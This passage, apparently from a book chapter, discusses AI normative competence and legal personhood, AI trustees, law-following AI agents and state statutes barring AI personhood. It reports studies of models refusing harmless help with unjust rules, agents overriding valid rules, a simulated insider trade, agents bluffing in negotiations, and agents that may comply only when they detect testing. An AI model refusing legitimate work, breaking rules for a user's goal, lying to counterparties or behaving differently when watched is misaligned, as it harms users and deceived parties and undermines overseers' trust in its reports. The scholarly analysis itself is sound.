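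A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a much stronger model. It did better with an added component that inferred what the rule might be from the debates and rewrote the newcomer's answers to fit.

The researchers then gave the established models some personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case the rule was to include a particular symbol, and the habits included using the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer concluded that every answer had to follow the rule and all the habits. Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To test whether models would too, the researchers limited answers to 200 words and gave the established models habits that used up many of those words, such as starting with a sonnet. The newcomer generally kept copying. Gemma 4 31B was the strongest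 model they used as the newcomer, and its accuracy and its compliance with the real rule both fell by more than half.

In terms of Hadfield's definition, these systems could adjust their behaviour but often failed to attribute the silence to the right cause. The debates they studied fit several rules. A newcomer could help narrow these down by leaving out "velmish" and seeing whether the others still replied. In these designs, however, the newcomer did not choose when to watch and when to take part, so it had little room to plan such tests. Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models lack normative competence. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion about these components, and a stronger newcomer that was free to experiment might do better.

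### Blind refusal

Lazar uses "normative competence" differently, to mean the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. An agent with Hadfield's kind of competence learns which rules a group enforces, but Lazar's kind also requires the ability to see when a rule does not deserve obedience.

Lazar thinks nearly every plausible account of personhood will require some normative competence. He means the moral and political status of someone who has rights against others, not legal personhood. Newborns are a problem for his claim too, because a baby can be wronged even though she recognises no reasons. The claim is more plausible for people who have to answer for their conduct.

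With two other philosophers, Lazar tested whether models can tell when a rule has lost its claim to obedience. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, created 1,290 requests for help with getting round a rule. In most of them the rule was what they call defeated, for one of four reasons:

- whoever imposed it had no authority to do so;
- its content was unjust or absurd;
- someone was applying it unfairly, for example to past conduct;
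- the user had a good reason to be an exception.

One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. In the remaining requests, which served as controls, the rule was fair and the model should refuse. The researchers collected answers from 18 model versions in seven model families, and another model sorted them.

In 19,430 answers about defeated rules, the models gave usable help only 24.6% of the time. Otherwise they refused, or offered sympathy and general information that didn't let the user do what he had asked about. They helped in 4.2% of the control cases, where the rules were fair, so they distinguished between good and bad rules, but not by much. The researchers call this pattern blind refusal. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of defeated rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also in 33.5% of the control cases, so it was mainly more willing to help with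 anything. The researchers found that Claude and Gemini were the best at distinguishing defeated rules from fair ones.

Some refusals may have been sensible for other reasons. An automatic check found that 57.4% of the requests about defeated rules required knowledge that could itself be dangerous. The check may have been too strict, but the models still declined 59.6% of the requests it didn't flag, which is the fairer figure to use. A model also has only the user's account and can't check whether his landlord really is discriminating, but it could give advice that applies if his account is accurate.

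In 57.5% of the cases with defeated rules, the models' answers discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, and then usually declined to help anyway. That percentage is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the model classifying the answers credited them with such discussion too readily. Still, this is another gap between judging and acting, with the models erring toward obedience.

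### Following a defeated rule

A model that refuses to help a tenant may not be following the landlord's rule, since that rule binds the tenant and not the model. The model is following its own rule, roughly that it should not help people break rules. Its developers presumably intended that rule to prevent harm. When a request is harmless and the landlord's rule is indefensible, refusing follows the wording of the model's rule but does not serve its purpose. A waiter who turned Derek away because of his guide dog would make the same mistake.

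Missing a defeat counts as following the rule badly only for some kinds of defeat. Some defeats are exceptions that a competent reader finds in the rule itself. The Supreme Court found one when it held that a sheriff who arrested a postman for murder had not broken the ban on obstructing the mail. A system that would have convicted the sheriff has not fully understood the ban. Similarly, someone who obeys an official with no authority is mistaken about which rules apply to him.

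Unjust rules raise a different problem. A clerk can apply a cruel but valid rule without error, and it would be odd to say that he follows it badly. He lacks the judgement to see that he should not be following it. A system with the same defect could pass every test of rule-following and still be dangerous if an unjust government used it.

Overriding valid rules is at least as serious a mistake as blind refusal. Many of the agents in the simulated offices treated the user's goal as reason enough to override a valid rule. If developers reduced blind refusal by making models generally more willing to set rules aside, they might produce more agents that do this. A better target is the difference between how often a model helps users get around defeated rules and how often it helps them get around sound ones. Grok 4 helped with more defeated rules than any other model, but its difference was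 only 24.5 percentage points.

It also matters whether the model is advising or acting. A tenant who gets advice about an unfair rule still decides what to do and bears most of the consequences. A payment agent that decides for itself that the second signature is unnecessary gives nobody a chance to object. Developers could therefore reasonably let a model speak freely about whether a rule deserves obedience, but require an agent that doubts a rule to stop and ask someone with the authority to lift it. An agent that can't reach anyone should normally leave the payment until morning, though it would need more freedom to act if waiting put somebody's life at risk.

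## An AI trustee and law-following AI agents: duties with or without personhood

The AI agents in the simulated offices broke rules that applied to the organisations using them. No law applied to the agents themselves, because courts treat AI systems as things that people own and use. Some lawyers think this should change as the systems take over more work. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, considered the question long before such systems existed, by asking whether a computer program could serve as a trustee.

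### A program in charge of a trust

A trustee holds property and manages it for someone else's benefit. For example, a woman might leave $200,000 to a trustee, who has to invest it, pay the income to her son while he lives, and pass the rest to her grandchildren when he dies.

Solum imagined programs taking over this work in three stages. In the first, a program buys shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. In the second, programs have become better investors than people, so people who set up trusts start to require the trustee to follow the program's advice. The human now signs documents for thousands of trusts and spends hardly any time on each. In the third, someone setting up a trust names the program as trustee, because a human charges a fee, might steal the money, and might overrule the program and make a bad investment.

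American law had no rule on whether an AI could be a trustee. It allowed human beings, governments and companies to be trustees. Under the *Second Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, even infants and insane people could be trustees, although a Virginia court removed an infant trustee in 1916. So a person could have the legal capacity to be a trustee without being able to do the work. Solum thought lawyers should start by asking whether an AI could do the work.

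### Paying for a breach

A trustee who invests carelessly must make up the loss. A program owns nothing it could pay with, but Solum argued that it could carry insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee. If the insurer pays, the beneficiary gets her money back whether or not the trustee has a mind.

But insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can put a program in prison. Solum replied that this matters only if punishing the program would serve some purpose. If the purpose is to deter theft, a program that cannot steal doesn't need deterring, and its honesty is a reason to prefer it. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, a faulty program seems to deserve nothing. If it is to teach the public a lesson, it is hard to see what people would learn from a program being switched off. He admitted that this left the matter unclear for anyone who thinks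 punishment is about more than deterrence, but pointed out that the same doubts apply to companies, which courts convict anyway. Trusts had also once worked at common law without the threat of a larceny conviction, because a trustee legally owned the trust property and so could not commit larceny by taking it.

The assumption that the program cannot steal now looks doubtful. Solum himself noted that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information from other AIs. The GPT-4 trading agent did something similar when it made an illegal insider trade in a simulation. Insurance would compensate such a trustee's victims, but it would not stop the trustee and might make the developer less careful.

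### Imperial Russian bonds

The other main objection was that a program could follow instructions but not exercise judgement. The *Restatement* gives the example of a man who leaves money in trust and directs the trustee to invest it in bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After a revolution, the new government refuses to honour the bonds. A court would tell the trustee not to buy them. A program might go on buying them, and Solum imagined it treating the low prices as a bargain.

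He considered several ways round this. The person setting up the trust could use broader terms, such as allowing investment through any major stock exchange, but she can't anticipate everything. The terms could require the program to hand over to a human when it could not continue, but the program would have to detect that something had gone wrong. Or the program might cope with the change by itself. In 1992 this would have required solving the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of getting a machine to work out which facts matter when a situation changes.

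A trustee also needs a sense of fairness. If the son in our example falls ill and needs more income, paying him more will leave less for the grandchildren, and the trustee has a duty to be impartial between them. If a beneficiary sues, the trustee has to decide whether to settle and whether its own lawyers are wasting the trust's money. Solum warned against romanticising human trustees, who often make these decisions badly. Still, the law had no separate category of trustee for simple trusts, so an AI would have to be good enough to manage trusts in general. He was open to creating such a category, but not if an unexpected lawsuit would leave the beneficiaries with a trustee that couldn't handle it.

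Solum argued that a program could be the trustee even if a human had to take over in a crisis. He compared this with a parent who appoints a friend as trustee on the understanding that someone else will take over if there is a lawsuit. If nobody ever sues, we wouldn't say that some unidentified lawyer had been the trustee all along. This seems right if the substitute has nothing to do until someone calls her. But if she has to keep checking whether the program has missed a crisis, such as a revolution, she is already doing part of the trustee's job.

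Language models have weakened the objection about judgement. The models that considered the purpose of a ban on dogs would probably see why a revolution matters to someone holding the old government's bonds. The experiments with toner and second signatures raise a different worry that an AI trustee might understand its duty and still not carry it out.

### Why behaviour counts for so much

Solum argued that the useful question when choosing a trustee is whether an AI can do the job, not whether it has an inner mental life. He illustrated this with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People pass in Chinese writing, and he uses the book to match the shapes of the characters and pass back suitable replies. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't. Searle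 concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if Searle is right, a program might still invest well and pay the right people, so his argument gives a beneficiary no reason to object to a program as trustee.

An AI's inner life matters more if it claims rights for its own sake. Solum imagined an AI that goes to court to argue that nobody may own it, because the American constitution forbids slavery. He still gave its behaviour a lot of weight, because we can't observe other people's consciousness directly and have to infer it from what they say and do. He accepted a presumption against a conscious computer, because as far as we know only brains have produced consciousness. But if an AI behaved in ways that only conscious beings had behaved before, that would be evidence that it was conscious.

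He did not think this evidence was conclusive. Scientists might discover which processes make people conscious and find that a particular AI lacked them and had been built only to show the outward signs of consciousness. This matters especially for language models, which learn from text in which people describe their own experiences. A model might therefore describe experiences convincingly whether or not it had any. Its fluency is better evidence that it can do a trustee's work than that it is conscious.

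### Legal actors

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require people to design them to obey those duties. The proposal mainly concerns future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent would be loyal to its user only within the law, so it would refuse if a company told it to break into a competitor's network.

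The law already expects human agents to refuse illegal instructions. An employee has no duty to carry out such an instruction, and she is personally liable if she does. This makes it harder for an employer to get crimes committed, because some employees will refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", which would remove this obstacle by doing whatever they were told. They are most concerned about government, where an official who wanted to spy on his opponents might need the help of dozens of people today, but only a few obedient programs in future. Suing him afterwards might not work, because various rules protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

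O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors" rather than legal persons. The law would treat them as taking actions of their own and as having duties. A legal actor would be roughly the reverse of a newborn, who has rights but can't do what a duty requires. They acknowledge that slavery is the troubling historical precedent for duties without rights, and reject it as a model. Solum had already wondered whether lawyers might need a new category for systems with humanlike abilities but without human moral psychology.

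The American jurist John Chipman Gray asked what the point would be in imposing a duty on something that can't understand the law or act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this objection by limiting duties to entities that can reason about the law and change their behaviour accordingly. They think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could see that someone was about to use it for murder, though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing. An agent would therefore need to understand a rule, notice when it applies and control its own conduct, but it would not have to be conscious or have interests of its own.

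Current models are better at understanding rules than at obeying them under pressure, so how they are designed matters a great deal. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's distinction between threatening people with penalties and changing the things they use. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers down without fines. Similarly, O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to give agents a strong motivation to obey the law, instead of relying only on lawsuits after something goes wrong. If this worked, the agent would be less like Holmes's bad man, who obeys only to avoid the penalty.

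### Cows, rocks and AI agents

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that laws impose duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. At present, telling an AI agent to follow the law is therefore like telling a cow or a rock to follow it. A developer who sincerely wants to build a law-following agent might find that nothing the agent could do would technically be illegal.

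One solution is to give AI agents actual duties, so that an agent could break competition law just as a human could. The alternative is to give them fictive duties, by saying that an agent has broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe admits that the fiction has advantages, since it needs no new legal category and is probably what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. Similarly, the King of England may be immune from prosecution, but we can still call his acts lawful or unlawful.

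He nevertheless prefers actual duties in some cases, for several reasons:

- Agents may soon do things that no human can do, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memories or dealing with hundreds of people at once. A jury would find it hard to imagine a human doing the same.
- Legislators may want laws that apply only to AI, such as a rule about when an agent may copy itself. No human could break such a law, so the comparison with a human would be useless.
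- Employers are liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one. To apply this rule to the user of an AI agent, a court must be able to say that the agent broke a duty.
- If the law already recognises AI agents as having duties, it will be easier to give them rights later, though nobody would have to.

The argument about laws written only for AI seems the strongest. The argument about unfamiliar abilities is weaker, because actual duties don't remove the difficulty. If one copy of an agent reads a warning and another copy sells the product, a court still has to decide whether "the agent" knew about the danger. Actual duties at least let judges develop a rule for such cases without pretending that the copies are one human being. The argument about employers is weaker than it seems because, as O'Keefe recognises, a legislature could make users liable for anything their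 AI agents do that would be a wrong if an employee did it. Someone who opposes rights for AI could reasonably regard the last item as a reason to stay with the fiction rather than as an advantage of actual duties.

A sceptic might also ask what an actual duty adds if the agent can't pay a fine or go to prison. Solum mentions a possible answer in a footnote. If the law made a tree liable for the damage its falling branches caused, the aim would be to get somebody to call a tree surgeon. An AI agent's duty could likewise set a standard that its developer and user have to meet. Visa Kurki describes a similar arrangement for an infant who owns a house, where the duty to pay tax is in the child's name but the guardian has to pay it.

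### A letter about a forklift

To see what these approaches would mean in practice, suppose a dealer in used machinery uses an AI agent to sell a forklift. The agent writes to a customer that the forklift passed its safety inspection in May, and the customer pays $12,000. The forklift had in fact failed, and the agent had read the inspection report. Under the *Model Penal Code*, it is an offence to make a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. The offender must know that the statement is false or be reckless about whether it is.

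If AI agents had actual duties, a court would have to decide whether this one knew its statement was false. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence. A court could adopt a rule that an agent knows any information people gave it for a task, which would include the report. It could read the reasoning the agent wrote down before sending the letter. It might one day rely on researchers who can trace the agent's internal processes. Judges and juries already infer what human defendants knew from outward evidence, so they could consider all of this evidence together.

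Another option is to drop the mental element and look only at conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an agent would certainly comply with this law if it never made a false statement to obtain property. They suggest marking the new offence with an asterisk, as "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish it from the human one. But suppose the inspector had forged the report and the agent had repeated it in good faith. If only the falsity of the statement mattered, the agent would have broken the law, though no seller could have done better. They also suggest a rule that avoids this problem by asking whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected harm.

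With fictive duties, the court would ask whether a human who had read the report and written the letter would have committed the offence. She would have, unless she had misread the report. This is easy to answer because salespeople also do what the agent did. It would be harder if one copy of the agent had read the report and then erased its memory before another copy wrote to 5,000 customers.

### Intent without a mind

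Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that legal intent has never simply meant a state of mind, so they would not look for guilt in the machine. Courts use intent to decide whether a contract binds someone, who deserves blame and which risks call for more care. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it had been a joke. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. American statutes also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", even when no human has reviewed the deal.

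On this functional account, a court can treat an AI system's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the system has a mind. Responsibility then passes to the people who chose to use it. Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal and compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in how the law treats such systems. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and many users of AI might not welcome the responsibility the argument places on them.

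Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a web server that required users to log in, while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of fault occurred together than when there were few, apparently because small repairs didn't work and it had to find a completely new approach.

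In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and reached agreement every time. They also bluffed without being told to, inventing budget limits and claiming costs that nobody had mentioned to them.

These results show more than the persistence of a thermostat, which has only one way to respond to a cold room. But an AI tool, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as another example of AI autonomy, though it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work. An agent that keeps to its goal may also just have been trained to finish tasks. The bluffing is more useful as evidence, because anyone who uses such agents in negotiations can learn from it what to expect.

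That expectation matters in the forklift case. Gervais and Nay think criminal punishment makes sense only for someone we can meaningfully blame, and the agent isn't such a someone. They would ask whether the dealer was reckless, meaning it knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it. The dealer might be guilty if it knew that such agents make false claims to close a sale and used one without any checks. If it avoided testing the agent so that it wouldn't find out, a court could treat it as having known.

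| Approach to the letter | Who would have broken the law | What the court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Actual duty with a mental element | The AI agent | Did the agent know the statement was false, judging by its files, reasoning or internal processes? |
| Actual duty based on conduct | The AI agent | Was the statement false? |
| Fictive duty | Nobody in the literal sense | Would a human who did the same have committed the offence? |
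| Recklessness, as in Gervais and Nay | The dealer | Did the dealer ignore a serious risk that the agent would lie? |

Under the recklessness approach, nobody is guilty of a crime if a dealer tests its agent carefully and the agent still lies. Gervais and Nay accept this and think that civil claims or regulators will often deal with such harm better than criminal courts. This seems right for the forklift, since the customer mainly wants her money back. Those remedies are less satisfactory when an agent helps an official spy on his opponents, and the proposal to design agents that refuse does more good there.

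### Agents that only appear to comply

The main practical objection to law-following AI is that an agent may only appear to comply. It might tell the truth about forklifts when it detects signs of a test, and lie when a real sale depends on it. A customer who receives a truthful letter has no complaint about that letter, even if the agent would have lied in other circumstances. But a requirement to design agents that follow the law concerns how they will act in cases nobody has tested.

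An agent's written reasoning may not settle the matter either, since a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn against treating reasoning that contains no guilty thoughts as proof of innocence. If developers know that judges will read the reasoning, they may also train agents to produce reasoning that looks respectable. Regulators would do better to test agents in conditions that closely resemble real work, including pressure to make a sale, and to keep checking samples of their work afterwards.

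The objection therefore doesn't defeat the proposal, but it is a reason not to rely on the proposal alone. If a company could escape liability by showing that its agent had passed a test for following the law, it would have a reason to focus on passing the test rather than on following the law. Developers and users should stay liable for the harm their agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues intend their proposal to complement such liability, not replace it.

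### Rights for whatever can act

If AI agents can have duties because they can act for reasons, it might seem that the same ability entitles them to rights. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave an argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that some people now apply to AI. In outline, it goes like this:

1. An agent who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good.
2. She cannot achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
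3. So she must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. She must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them away.
5. Her reason for claiming this right is just that she is an agent with purposes.
6. So she must accept, if she is consistent, that every agent with purposes has the same right.

The conclusion would cover an AI agent with purposes of its own, because it does not mention human beings. If the argument works, it would be unjust to give a legal actor duties but no rights, at least if that actor were an agent in Gewirth's sense.

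Many philosophers reject the fourth step. A burglar needs his freedom to go on burgling, and hopes that the police won't take it away. But he can hope for this without believing that they owe him his freedom or would be doing wrong if they arrested him.

The first step is doubtful for current AI agents. The agent that kept trying to build a server was pursuing a goal, but this doesn't show that it regarded the server as good or that cancelling the task would have been a loss to it. A human programmer also gets tasks from her boss, but she has purposes of her own, such as paying her rent and seeing her children. An AI agent would have a better claim if it formed lasting aims that nobody had given it and gave up other things to pursue them. O'Keefe and colleagues take no position on whether AI agents should have rights, but they expect that people will be strongly tempted to grant them rights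 once the agents are important to the economy.

### Personhood as a tool

Other arguments for personhood depend on what it would achieve for people. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, often to solve a particular governance problem. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer. Their view is close to Kurki's bundle theory, except that Kurki thinks a legal person must at least have interests. Leibo and colleagues argue that a society can give an AI system only the useful parts of the bundle. For example, an AI agent that makes contracts could have a registered identity and a fund for paying its debts, like the Roman slave's *peculium*.

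This would be useful if an agent kept operating after its owner had died or disappeared. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem by letting people sue the ship itself. But if the owner can be found and has money, suing the owner is simpler, and a separate fund might only limit what the victim can recover.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that are as capable as humans and pursue goals people don't share. They fear that such systems and humans would become strategic rivals, and that existing law would make conflict more likely. To reduce that risk, they propose letting the systems own property, make contracts and bring some claims in court.

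In a simple example with invented numbers, humans and an AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each. Now suppose the law lets them trade, and trade is worth an extra 2 to each side if both hold back. Peace then gives each side 5, more than the 4 it could get by attacking alone.

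Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. And if one side were so strong that it could gain 6 by attacking, the prospect of trade would not restrain it. The argument therefore works best for AI systems roughly as powerful as the people they deal with, and trade would give little protection from much stronger ones. The argument requires less of the systems than most accounts of personhood do. They would have to understand a contract and foresee what they would lose by breaking it, which Holmes's bad man can do.

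### The case against personhood

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024) that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. This seems too strong as a claim about legal rights, because legislatures have given rights to companies, and Solum mentions that Roman temples and medieval church buildings once had them. It is more plausible as a claim about moral rights, because nobody can wrong a machine that has no interests, though it is harder to know whether every future machine will lack interests.

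Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) makes the political objection that rich people have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid answering for their misdeeds, and predicts that robot personhood will serve them in the same way. This is a serious risk, even if agents have duties but no rights. A company whose agent had lied about a forklift might claim that only the agent broke the law. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that calling the agent an actor makes its developers' responsibility clearer, because they created and deployed something that can act. This reply is fair only if the statute that gives agents duties also keeps their developers and users liable.

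*Tool or Colleague?* criticises supporters of rights for AI because they often present legal personhood as expanding step by step to companies, animals, trees and then machines, as if each extension justified the next. The criticism is sound, because the reasons differ from case to case. An elephant might be made a legal person because it can suffer in a zoo, and a company because it lets people own things together. Supporters of personhood for AI have to say which reason applies to AI.

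Judges may still find the comparison between AI and corporations attractive. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks that American law historically reserved rights such as free speech for human beings, but that it may eventually recognize some form of AI personhood. Lawyers reason by analogy, so they could build a case on the rights that corporations already have.

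For present systems, the case against personhood is stronger than the case for it. Gervais and Nay argue that holding users responsible already achieves what personhood would achieve in practice, and the examples of the trustee and the forklift mostly support them. In both, the victim needs someone who can pay for the harm and has a reason to prevent it, and a person or company can usually fill that role. The arguments from agency and from safety concern systems with lasting aims of their own, and would be worth reconsidering if such systems appeared.

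### Statutes that rule it out

Some legislatures have barred AI personhood without waiting for the courts. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. The ban also covers plants, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects.

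Neither statute mentions any ability that AI lacks. An AI system that met every test in this chapter of the law, from managing a trust to refusing illegal orders, would still not be a person in Idaho or Utah, just as a chimpanzee would not. The legislators based the rule on what kind of thing AI is, much like the judges who ruled that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human. Such a rule is easy to apply, and legislatures can change it more easily than courts can change a precedent. But it gives no reason for excluding AI, so it is little help in deciding what to do about systems very different from today's.

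Bills in other states do mention a capacity. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood. It would also stop them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026. Legislators in Missouri have proposed a similar measure, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, and a bill filed in Oklahoma for the 2026 session would also deny personhood to AI.

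Sentience, the ability to feel, is relevant to whether a being needs protection. It matters much less to whether an entity can bear duties, since a company can bear them without feeling anything and a newborn cannot, despite being able to feel. A statute declaring that AI is not sentient does not determine whether it is. If scientists later found good evidence that some system could suffer, the declaration would be false, but judges in Ohio might still have to apply it.

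The ban on AI company officers may have more practical effect than the declaration. According to Gervais and Nay, the law of several American states already lets an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company would be a legal person that could own property and make contracts, and the AI would make its decisions. A statute that only denies personhood to the AI would not obviously prevent this.

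It is also unclear whether the statutes in Idaho and Utah would prevent a legislature or court from giving AI agents duties. O'Keefe and colleagues define a legal person as having both rights and duties, so under their definition a legal actor with only duties is not a person and the statutes would not apply. But John Salmond's definition requires only rights *or* duties, and a judge who used it could conclude that the statutes forbid giving an AI agent duties because doing so would make it a person. A state that wanted law-following AI but no AI persons would be wise to say so explicitly.

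Legislators who have written about unlawful conduct by AI have mostly used the fictive approach. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that covered conduct by an AI model that would be a crime "if committed by a human". The version of New York's RAISE Act introduced in March 2025 used the same test. A Rhode Island bill of 2025 proposed to make developers strictly liable for certain harms if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime when done by "an adult human of sound mind". Courts use a similar standard when they assess the capacity of a child or a defendant who may be insane. But the bill would not require the AI to have a mind, because a court would imagine a competent adult in its place.
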